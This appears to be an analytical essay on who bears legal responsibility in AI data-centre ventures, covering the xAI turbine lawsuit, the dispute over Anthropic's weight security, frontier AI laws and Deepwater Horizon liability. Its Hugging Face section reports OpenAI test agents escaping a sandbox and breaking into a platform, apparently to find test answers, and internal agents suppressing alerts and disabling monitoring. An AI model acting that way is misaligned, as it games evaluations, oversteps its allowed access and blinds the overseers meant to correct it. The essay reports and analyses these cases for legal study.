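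In Southaven, the companies argue that the turbines are "mobile sources", a category meant for vehicles and movable engines, and so fall outside Mississippi's permit rules. They also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue under the Act, and that the Constitution does not allow Congress to let private groups enforce federal law. Judge Debra Brown rejected all three arguments and refused to dismiss the case on October 30, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), a blog post that relays CNBC's quotations from her opinion. She has not decided whether the companies broke the law.

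Earlier in October she had allowed the Justice Department to join the suit but held that it could not dismiss the case on its own authority, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) explains. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) describes citizen suits as "an essential backstop" for communities whose regulators fail them. Earthjustice is an environmental law group and hardly neutral, but the description fits this case, in which the government that normally enforces the Act sided with the polluter and tried to end the suit. Bot Mutiny also reports that xAI has told a federal appeals court that the US military relies on Grok for targeting. If judges give weight to such arguments, neighbours may find it harder to enforce ordinary permit rules against a host with military customers.

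Press reports disagree about who the defendant is. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, names SpaceX, while Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* names X.AI Corp. The confusion is understandable after the merger, but it matters legally. The suit names xAI and MZX Tech and leaves out three other companies with a part in the turbines:

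- The turbine supplier provided the machines. The Act's permit duties fall on whoever owns or operates a source of pollution, so a supplier is exposed only if it kept the ownership or helps to run the turbines.
- SpaceX owns the defendants. Owning a polluter does not normally make a parent company liable, although the Samarco dam case shows how a court can reach a shareholder. An order to stop the turbines would restrain SpaceX to some extent anyway, because federal injunctions also bind anyone who knowingly helps a defendant to defy them.
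- Anthropic pays for computing that the turbines help to power. It neither owns nor runs them, so the Act gives it no duty to check their permits.

Anthropic could still be hurt if the NAACP wins its suit, which asks the court to shut down the turbines. A shutdown could put part of Anthropic's contract at risk, according to a July report by the Chinese business outlet TMTPost, *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*. TMTPost also expected that a judge who ordered a shutdown might give SpaceX time to comply. If power ran short, SpaceX would decide whether to shut off Anthropic's chips or Grok's first, unless the contract settles the matter.

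If the neighbours won a citizen suit, the court could order the company to obtain permits and install controls, but any fines would go mainly to the US Treasury. A family in Southaven with an asthmatic child would have to bring a separate claim for its medical bills and prove that the turbines caused the illness.

The first site's history was public when Anthropic signed, so the company cannot plausibly claim that it was unaware of the problem. Willison quotes Andy Masley, a writer who usually defends data centres against exaggerated criticism, as saying that he would not run his computing there. Making valid permits a condition of paying rent would have been a simple remedy, but neither company's published summary of the deal mentions such a condition.

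### Who counts as an insider?

The security of Anthropic's model weights became a subject of public dispute in November 2025, six months before the SpaceX deal. Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that hosts online discussion of AI safety, argued that Anthropic was breaking its own security policy through its choice of companies to host the weights.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. The company's best models had reached a level called ASL-3, at which it promised to be highly protected against most attempts to steal the weights. The promise covered attackers such as criminal hackers and "corporate espionage teams", but excluded some others, including the most capable state programmes and "sophisticated insiders".

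Habryka's argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The weights are at most as safe as the machines that hold them, and Anthropic sends them to many ordinary data centres that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run.
2. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate spies, and it made no exception for spies who work for its hosts.
3. The hosts employ, or could assemble, people with the necessary skills, and a senior executive could give them physical access to the machines.
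4. A competent team with that access could copy the weights.

It follows that Anthropic had promised a level of protection it did not have. Habryka thought the theft unlikely, estimating a roughly 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. But the policy committed Anthropic to protecting against a class of attackers, and he saw no exemption in it for those who were unlikely to try.

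Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it runs its models, including in clouds, and that he could not discuss particular partners. This in effect denies the fourth premise, but outsiders cannot easily check it without the details. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, mainly disputed the second premise. Anthropic had amended the policy in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, and he thought this exclusion covered the danger Habryka described. He also doubted that executives at these companies would approve a theft from a partner, and said that his main worry about models of this generation was terrorists acting alone or in small groups.

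Most of the argument was then about the word "insider". The policy defined a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Habryka had taken insiders to mean Anthropic's own staff, and so had the people he asked. He guessed that readers would picture 50 to 100 people, whereas a definition that included the hosts' data centre staff might cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky cited the US government cybersecurity agency's definition of an insider threat, which he thought was closer to his own reading. He had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and he did not believe thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had it. He said he was not sure why the policy was worded differently.

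I think Habryka was right to focus on this. A Google executive without authorised access to the weights is not an insider in Karnofsky's narrower sense, so the promise to resist corporate spies covers that executive. If the wider sense is correct, the promise leaves out the corporate spies closest to the machines. Anthropic can escape this dilemma only by showing that such people could not take the weights.

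A company that hosts Anthropic's models may be able to steal their weights. Karnofsky guessed that such a theft would be quite difficult, though he was not personally confident. Another participant in the exchange cited Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its own staff can reach a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gap in that claim. Habryka answered that data centre hardware has a poor record against people with unlimited physical access, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on the extra protections hosts would need. Both points can be true, since a design that stops a dishonest technician may not stop the whole company. Habryka had the better case on the wording of the policy. There is too little public evidence to say whether the weights were exposed, and the answer probably differs from host to host.

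Version 2.2 of the policy, which was in force at the time, did require Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic therefore kept the duty when it moved the weights, much as a hirer keeps a non-delegable duty when it brings in a contractor. Unlike the hirer, Anthropic wrote this duty itself and can change it. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 to rely more on published risk reports and less on fixed commitments. Karnofsky had said during the dispute that the older version probably contained too much specific detail. A customer or a neighbour could not have enforced either version.

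Habryka's argument applies more strongly to SpaceX. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, but they also sell Claude to their own customers and make money when it does well. SpaceX earns rent from Anthropic and hopes to overtake it. Anthropic should therefore rely less on SpaceX's goodwill than on Amazon's, although none of this is evidence that SpaceX would steal anything. Getting caught would expose SpaceX to criminal charges and frighten away its other tenants.

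### How cloud contracts divide security

Cloud companies usually describe security as a shared responsibility. The host protects the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer protects whatever it puts on the machines. The division depends on the service. A customer that rents bare machines has to secure more of the software than one that buys a finished product. Each company also needs information that the other holds.

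| Task | Who usually owes it | What the other company needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, doors and cameras | Host | Who entered the halls where its model runs |
| Repair and disposal of machines | Host | Whether a discarded disk once held its model |
| Network | Host for the cables and equipment, customer for its own settings | Which large transfers are normal |
| Accounts and passwords | Customer | Which of the customer's staff may request changes |
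| Encryption and its keys | Customer, often with the host's tools | Whether the host's staff can ever reach the keys |
| Reporting an intrusion | Each company for its own part | What happened, quickly enough to act |

SpaceX's summary of the Anthropic agreements lists chips, storage and networking but does not mention security. It says that Anthropic keeps the rights to its models. Those rights would help Anthropic sue a thief or stop a rival from using a stolen model, but they do not oblige anyone to prevent the theft. An audit like the one NCC Group did for Amazon would be more useful, particularly at Colossus II, where Anthropic's models and Grok share a site and the host's engineers have an incentive to look at a rival's models.

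The short notice period also creates a security problem. When a tenant leaves, its model must be erased from every disk that held it, and SpaceX describes the storage it provides as "exabyte-scale", or at least a million terabytes. If SpaceX wanted the machines back quickly to train Grok, it would be rushing to erase a competitor's most valuable files. Anthropic can reduce the risk by encrypting the weights and destroying the keys when it leaves, which it can do without SpaceX's help if it alone controls the keys.

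If thieves took the weights because SpaceX had been careless, the contract would determine what SpaceX owed Anthropic. Cloud contracts often cap the host's liability at about twelve months of fees and exclude lost profits. At $3.1 billion a month, such a cap would be about $37 billion, more than seven times the $5 billion loss in the hypothetical theft from the project company. But that money would go to Anthropic, not to the hospitals and banks that the thieves attacked. They have no contract with SpaceX, so to recover anything from it they would have to persuade a court that a data-centre host owes a duty of care to third parties harmed by the use of weights stolen from its customer.

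## Whom the AI safety laws hold responsible

Any duty to protect the victims in the theft example has to come from the law. Three laws deal directly with the safety of the most capable AI models: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the AI Act in the European Union. Each puts its duties on the company that develops a model. A company that only owns or runs the data centre has no duties under the two American laws and no direct duties under the European one. When several companies develop a model together, the three laws can hold different companies responsible, and in one case California's law may hold no company responsible.

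### California: the company that trains the model

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), in force since January 1, 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later rounds of training. At typical efficiency, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about a month to perform that many operations. The law doesn't cover a developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing than the threshold.

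Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

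The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning one with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of its affiliates. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A start-up with no sales therefore counts as large if its parent company has $2 billion in revenue. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must explain how it protects unreleased model weights. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

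The duty to follow a published framework would have changed the dispute over Anthropic's security policy, which took place two months before the law took effect. If a large developer now promises in its framework to protect its weights on other companies' machines and doesn't, the attorney general can sue it. The developer can still weaken the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

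The reporting duty is narrower than it first appears. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

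A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

Under these definitions, the developer in the theft example would have to report the theft if a patient died when the hospitals' systems went down. If the thieves instead attacked only banks, causing $5 billion in losses but no injuries, the developer would have a respectable argument that it did not need to report the theft. The thieves took the model from the developer, and they were directing it, so it did not act without human oversight.

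### New York: a joint venture counts as a person

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copy California's tests for who counts as a developer or a large developer, along with its four kinds of incident. New York gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

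The most useful difference for compute ventures is that New York's law defines "person", while SB 53 does not. New York's definition includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert", so partners who train a model together can jointly be a frontier developer, even if they never set up a company.

New York will also require large developers to disclose some of their owners. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held large developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of at least 50 percent. The developer must update its statement when ownership of the model changes hands, or pay $1,000 for each day it fails to file. The state would learn that an investment fund owned a fifth of a private developer, but the fund would not have to do anything about safety.

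Another clause preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for the harm. After a theft, for example, the developer could blame the host's guards. The clause does not make the host liable, and the act gives victims no right to sue either company. Victims would still need to prove their case under ordinary negligence law.

The federal government may challenge both state laws. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as prime targets of a presidential order that directs federal agencies to contest burdensome state AI laws.

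### The European Union: the company whose name is on the model

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Guidelines published in July by the European Commission (2025) explain that a provider is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, wherever the company is based. If a retailer paid a laboratory to train a model and then sold it under the retailer's brand, the EU would treat the retailer as the provider, whereas California would first consider whether the laboratory was responsible.

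The Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. The provider must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Under the guidelines, these duties start with the main training run, well before any customer has access to the model.

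The guidelines give one example of a shared project, in which a consortium has a model "developed for it by different individuals or organisations" and then places it on the market. In that case, "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider", but the consortium itself "might be the provider", depending on the case.

This example does not quite fit companies that train a model themselves and for themselves. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) paraphrases it as covering models developed "by or for" a consortium, but the Commission wrote only "for". Regulators may well treat both situations alike, but the partners cannot be sure of this, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

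Making the coordinator responsible gives the Commission a single company to contact, but the coordinator may be a small office that schedules meetings, with little money and no authority to stop a training run. The Act caps fines for providers of these models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap would be €15 million for a coordinator with a turnover of €2 million, and €1.5 billion for a member with a turnover of €50 billion. Partners could be tempted to choose a small coordinator to lower the cap, but the case-by-case test lets the Commission disregard that choice.

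The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since August 2, 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It can also demand information, require a provider to reduce a risk, and order the recall of a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### Three ventures

Three hypothetical ventures show where the laws agree. In the first, a developer rents computing power from a host. In the second, two developers train one model together. In the third, a project company owns the model weights.

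| Venture | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer rents from a host | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it releases the model under its own name |
| Two developers train one model | Unclear if neither uses enough computing on its own | Both together, but the act does not say which one files reports | Whichever releases it under its own name; in a consortium, usually the coordinator |
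| A project company owns the weights | Whoever trained the model or initiated the training | The same as in California | The project company, if it releases the model under its own name |

The rental is easy. The developer trains the model and sells it, so all three laws hold it responsible.

Read literally, California's SB 53 would cover the model produced by the joint training run but neither of the companies that made it. Suppose each company supplies 6 × 10^25 operations. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model. But to be a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, enough computing on the model to pass the threshold, and neither company has done so alone.

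A court would probably resist that reading, because SB 53 tells courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. The court could treat the partners as one person, or decide that each of them used all the computing. The legislature could also copy New York's definition of a person. The state has a regular chance to fix this, because the California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition of "frontier developer" each year, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

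New York's definition closes the gap but leaves the partners to decide who reports an incident. Offshore oil law avoids this problem by requiring a designated operator. AI developers could name one in their contract, but their choice would not bind the state.

In Europe, responsibility depends on who sells the model. If only one partner releases it there, that partner is the provider. If both sell it under their own brands, both seem to fit the definition of a provider. But "placing on the market" means making the model available for the first time, so a partner that launched a week later could argue that the first launch had already placed it on the market. If one partner later trained the model further by itself, it would become the provider of the modified version under the Commission's rule of thumb if the further training used more than a third of the original computing, or 4 × 10^25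 operations here.

For the project company, ownership of the weights matters much less than one might expect. Suppose it has the same three owners as in the theft example, holding 40, 40 and 20 percent, and employs its own researchers. It is clearly a frontier developer under both state laws. But it has no revenue in its first year, so it counts as a large frontier developer only if one of its owners controls it.

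Neither state defines control. Any two of these owners can outvote the third, so the company's lawyers would argue that none of them controls it and their revenue does not count. If they were right, the project company would have no duty to publish a safety framework, even if its owners earned $100 billion between them. It would still have to report incidents, but it could not be fined for failing to do so, because the penalties cover only large developers. If one owner held 80 percent, its revenue would almost certainly count. A venture can therefore reduce its legal duties by dividing its shares more evenly.

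This matters less if the developer trains the model under a contract with the project company. The developer is then responsible under both state laws and probably has enough revenue to qualify as large. The project company may be responsible too, since ordering the work could count as "initiating" the training. In Europe, the provider is whichever of the two companies sells the model under its own name or brand.

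### What a host owes

DWT concludes that a company that only hosts a model is not a frontier developer in New York, and the same wording in SB 53 supports that reading in California. A host that also trains its own models is responsible only for those. If Grok-5 passes the threshold, SpaceX will have to report an incident in which it lost control of Grok and someone died. It would not have to report the same incident if it involved Claude, even if both models ran in the same data center.

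A host may report voluntarily, because both states must accept reports from members of the public, but few hosts are likely to report a tenant that pays them billions. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. A technician at a company that only hosts models would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The laws can still affect hosts through their contracts. Under European law, a model's provider is responsible for the security of the model's physical infrastructure, even if another company owns it. If OpenAI's models at Abilene are sold in Europe, OpenAI would have to answer to the Commission for doors and cameras that Oracle controls. OpenAI would therefore need a contract that lets it inspect them and requires Oracle to report any break-in quickly.

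Such a promise would also help in California, where the developer's 15 days to report an incident start only when it discovers the incident. If the host waited a month to tell the developer about a theft, the developer would not be late and the host would have broken no reporting duty under SB 53. Requiring the host to tell the developer within a day would be a small burden.

American export controls apply to data centres. A company that rents out advanced chips may need a licence if it knows that a customer will use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction, or for military intelligence work in countries such as China. Complying depends on knowing who rents the machines, which the host is well placed to find out.

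These controls concern who the customer is and what the model is for, and they do little about a dangerous training run by an ordinary American developer. But they undermine the argument that data centres are too far removed from the models to have any duties, and some proposals would also give hosts safety duties.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies share AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five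 customer datasets.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), 15 state attorneys general write that Hugging Face also told the FBI, and that OpenAI worked out only afterward that its own models were responsible. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

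So the developer could have prevented the attack, but the victim learned of it first. Whoever hosted the test might have noticed unusual traffic leaving the building, though traffic from several hundred agents would be easy to miss in a large data centre. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, none specifically about the companies that host its computers.

KQED gives two reasons why SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. The first is that nobody died or was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic, which rules out three of the four kinds of incident. The second is that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

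The second reason is weaker. The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and did not want the models to escape, so the attorney general could argue that the exclusion does not apply. He would still have to show that the models used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, and breaking out through a software flaw may not count as deception.

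A later case fits the fourth definition better. Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were doing ordinary work, so the exclusion for evaluations would not help OpenAI, but the state would still need to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported the case to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

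New York's law would not have made much difference if it had been in force, because it defines incidents the same way. Its shorter deadline helps only after the developer has noticed an incident that meets the definition.

### What the authorities have done since

The 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3. They told it to stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them safely, and to protect employees who reported problems. They relied on consumer protection and data privacy laws that OpenAI may have broken, not on a special AI law. Three weeks later, Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

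The European Commission gained the power to demand information and impose fines on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI announced the incident. It can ask how OpenAI tests and contains its models, but a fine would depend on whether the AI Act covers such tests.

OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover the models, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This argument is strongest for the unreleased model that took part in the attack and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, which was apparently already on sale. The Commission's guidelines also weaken the argument, because they treat a provider's duty to manage risk as continuous from the start of the main training run. A court may have to decide how a model can be covered during training but exempt during testing.

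California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. Xinhua lists California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance as the legal grounds, but not SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

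OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident. Other laboratories may have the same problem, but that would not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own.

The lawsuit could cost OpenAI far more or far less than SB 53's penalties. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. Courts have often counted violations by the number of people misled, which would produce a much larger sum. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

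The public nuisance claim matters most to hosts because California courts have applied public nuisance law to companies that helped to create a nuisance as well as to those that created it directly. Bonta has not sued a host, and such a case would be hard to win against a company that only supplied electricity and machines. A host that knew its tenant's models were attacking other companies and kept the machines running would have a much weaker defence.

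## The Macondo well: an operator, two minority partners and their contractors

American courts have already ruled on what a company owes when it owns part of a dangerous project and leaves the work to a partner. On April 20, 2010, gas from the Macondo oil well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, exploded aboard the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 men and injuring at least 17 others. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico until July 15. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana later found that about 3.19 million barrels had spilled.

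Three oil companies owned the well. BP, the operator, held 65 percent. Anadarko, a Texas company, held 25 percent, and MOEX, which belonged to the Japanese group Mitsui, held 10 percent. Their joint venture was unincorporated, so no project company shielded the owners from liability for the damage. BP hired Transocean to supply the rig and its crew, and Halliburton to cement the well and help monitor it. In the theft example, the cloud company is in BP's position and the investment fund is in Anadarko's.

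### What the operating agreement gave each partner

BP won the Macondo lease from the US government in 2008 and later signed a joint operating agreement with Anadarko and MOEX. This is the usual contract between co-owners of an oil project, and it named BP as operator and set out how the three would share the costs. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order* (2011), BP typically paid the bills and then charged the others for their shares. On a $10 million bill, Anadarko owed $2.5 million and MOEX $1 million.

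As operator, BP studied the geology, designed the well, obtained the permits, and hired and oversaw the contractors. Non-operating partners under an agreement of this kind usually vote on budgets and on the plan for each well, receive data and reports, and can decline to join some operations. They do not give orders to the rig crew, and they can usually remove the operator only for something serious, such as insolvency or gross negligence. A partner that thought a decision was dangerous could call BP, refuse to approve more money or complain to the regulator, but BP could keep drilling in the meantime.

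The partners' main power was therefore over spending, which was poorly suited to improving safety because most safety checks cost money. By April 9, BP was about $60 million over budget and 54 days behind schedule, and each further day cost it roughly $1 million. At their usual shares, Anadarko and MOEX would have owed $21 million of that overrun, so they had the same financial reason as BP to finish quickly.

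### Three hours of bad readings

*Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), which Judge Carl Barbier of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana wrote after a trial without a jury, gives the most detailed official account of the evening. The trouble started on April 9, when BP drilled the last 100 feet of the well with little or no safety margin. Barbier found that decision dangerous and "motivated by profit". The drilling left the rock fragile and the well full of debris, so the cement meant to seal the bottom went to the wrong place.

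BP had two chances to discover this. Another contractor's team was on the rig, ready to check the cement with instruments, but BP sent it back to shore before it did so. The court concluded that BP mainly wanted to save time and money (Van Hende and Wawryk, 2014, *Gross Negligence under the US Clean Water Act and General Maritime Law*).

The second chance was a pressure test. The crew replaced some of the heavy drilling fluid in the well with seawater, which is lighter and so pushes back less against the oil and gas below. They then let out the remaining pressure and watched the gauges. The pressure in a sealed well would stay at zero, so a rise would mean that something was leaking in.

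On April 20 the pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch and stayed there. A second pipe, the kill line, showed no pressure and no flow because something had blocked it. BP's supervisors on the rig relied on the kill line's reading and declared the test a success at about 7:55 p.m., and Transocean's crew agreed. They attributed the pressure in the drill pipe to a "bladder effect", an explanation no company defended at trial.

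At 8:52 p.m. one of the supervisors, Donald Vidrine, spoke by phone with Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston. According to BP's interview notes, Hafle told him that a properly arranged test could not show pressure in one pipe and none in the other. Hafle could have checked the well's data on his desk computer, but he did not pursue the matter. The call ended at 9:02, and the gas took about another 36 minutes to pass the blowout preventer, a stack of emergency valves on the seabed. If BP had ordered a new test in that time, the crew would have begun by stopping the pumps and closing a valve, which alone would have prevented the blowout. At 9:14 Vidrine told the crew to restart the pumps. The first explosion came at 9:49.

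| | What they knew that evening | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| BP's supervisors on the rig | Both readings, and later Hafle's warning | Declare the test a failure |
| BP's engineers in Houston | Live data; Hafle had also heard both readings | Order a new test |
| Transocean's crew | Both readings, apparently without Hafle's warning | Stop work without BP's permission |
| Anadarko and MOEX | Only the data that reached their offices | Telephone BP |

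The partners could have done very little between 8 and 9 p.m. An Anadarko engineer who happened to be watching would have had to spot the problem, find the right person at BP, and persuade a company that had just disregarded its own specialist. The partners had a better opportunity in the 11 days after BP drilled the last 100 feet, when either one could have asked for the cement check and offered to pay its share of the cost of the delay.

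Partners also depend on the operator to find out what went wrong. BP said in its published investigation that it had "found no evidence" that anyone on the rig had consulted anyone off it about the pressure, although its investigators had notes of Hafle's call. Barbier called the statement "patently false" and inferred that BP had left out the call to avoid more blame. A presidential commission had meanwhile traced the disaster to management failures at BP, Transocean and Halliburton. Van Hende and Wawryk regret that the court gave only three paragraphs to BP's system for preventing catastrophic accidents, which other investigators had heavily criticised.

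### August 2011: no duty to step in

Fishermen, hotels and other businesses sued the two minority partners for negligence. Barbier (2011), in *Order and Reasons*, dismissed those claims before any trial.

Barbier treated BP as if it were an independent contractor working for its partners. Under the precedent he applied, a company that hires an independent contractor is liable for the contractor's carelessness only if the work is ultra-hazardous or the company keeps operational control. Courts in that region do not class offshore drilling as ultra-hazardous. The agreement made BP solely responsible for drilling, and nobody alleged that either partner had staff on the rig. The victims replied that they were accusing the partners of their own carelessness, not BP's, but Barbier held that describing the claim this way did not make it stronger.

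He also ruled that any access to information the partners may have had gave them no duty "to intercede in an independent contractor's operations", especially because nobody had alleged that the partners knew anything BP and Transocean did not.

That last point limits how far the ruling extends to compute ventures. It would protect the fund in the theft example, which knows the least about the model. The developer is also a non-operating partner, but it may know things about its model that the cloud company running the site cannot find out. If the developer saw signs of a theft and kept quiet, it could not rely on Barbier's added reason and would have to argue only that it lacked control.

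The ruling should also reassure investors who worry that monitoring a venture closely makes them liable. In the precedent Barbier relied on, the company that hired the contractor had its own representative on the platform but still lacked operational control. Under these cases, a partner can send an engineer, read the data and ask awkward questions, but it takes on much more legal risk if it gives orders. However, if a partner has no duty to act on what it learns, negligence law gives it little reason to monitor the venture at all.

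### February 2012: the owners pay without fault

The government could instead pursue the partners under two statutes that apply even to companies that were not careless. Under the Oil Pollution Act, the companies that lease the area around an offshore well are strictly liable for a spill beneath the surface. They owe the full cost of removing the oil and, under the limit then in force, up to $75 million for other damage. Under the Clean Water Act, the owner or operator of the facility that spilled the oil owes a penalty, which at the time was up to $1,100 per barrel.

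In *Order and Reasons* (2012), Judge Barbier of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana held BP and Anadarko jointly and severally liable under the Oil Pollution Act. The government could therefore have sought the whole clean-up bill from Anadarko, despite its 25 percent share. MOEX had just settled and was not part of the ruling.

Anadarko contested the penalty, arguing that Transocean's rig had spilled the oil because it entered the sea through the rig's broken pipe and blowout preventer. Barbier answered that the oil had started to move uncontrollably in the well, and that the pipe was only a "passive conduit". On Anadarko's theory, the liable company would have changed again in July, when engineers placed a new cap on top and oil briefly flowed out of it. He also relied on the purpose of the two laws. BP and Anadarko "stood to profit directly from the oil", while Transocean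 earned a fee for the use of its rig. In June 2014, an appeals court upheld the ruling on penalties.

The $75 million cap protects a passive partner less than it appears to. It does not apply if a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill, even if the company that broke the rule was only working under a contract with the liable party. Barbier at first refused to lift the cap because of the failed cement, but in 2014 he corrected himself and held that such a failure could lift it. BP had already waived the cap for itself, but Anadarko had not. Under a literal reading of the Act, a partner could lose the cap because of a mistake by an operator it had no power to direct.

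### September 2014: gross negligence and the split of fault

The 2014 trial findings determined the maximum penalty BP faced for its own conduct. Under the Clean Water Act, the maximum rises to $4,300 per barrel if a spill results from gross negligence or wilful misconduct. BP argued that gross negligence requires a company to know about the risk and ignore it. Barbier adopted the government's broader definition, an extreme departure from the care the situation requires, regardless of anyone's state of mind. He also found that BP had been reckless, so it would have lost under either definition. BP's handling of the pressure test was enough by itself to establish gross negligence, and so was the series of smaller failures before and after it.

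JD Supra's *BP found grossly negligent for Deepwater* put BP's exposure at up to $18 billion, which at $4,300 per barrel corresponds to a spill of about 4.2 million barrels. In January 2015 the court found that 3.19 million barrels had spilled, which reduced the maximum to $13.7 billion. Without the finding of gross negligence, the maximum would have been $3.5 billion.

Barbier divided the fault for the accident among the three companies on trial:

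- BP bore 67 percent. It had made the decisions that created the danger, over days and weeks in which it could consider its choices.
- Transocean bore 30 percent. Its crew misread the test and reacted too slowly to the gas, and the company had neglected the blowout preventer. One of the preventer's two control units had a weak battery and the other had a wiring fault. Barbier thought that the valves would probably have sealed the well if either had worked.
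- Halliburton bore 3 percent, for its part in monitoring the well. Its cement was unstable, and Barbier called its conduct over the cement "egregious", including the destruction of computer simulations after the accident. But the unstable mixture had not caused the blowout, so it added nothing to Halliburton's share.

The percentages do not include Anadarko and MOEX because they were not on trial. One Transocean company owned the rig, a second had chartered it and signed the contract with BP, a third employed the crew and a fourth employed the managers on shore. The rig's owner was not liable for negligence because the problems arose after it had handed the rig over. A company that owns chips and leases them to a data centre's operator might make a similar argument.

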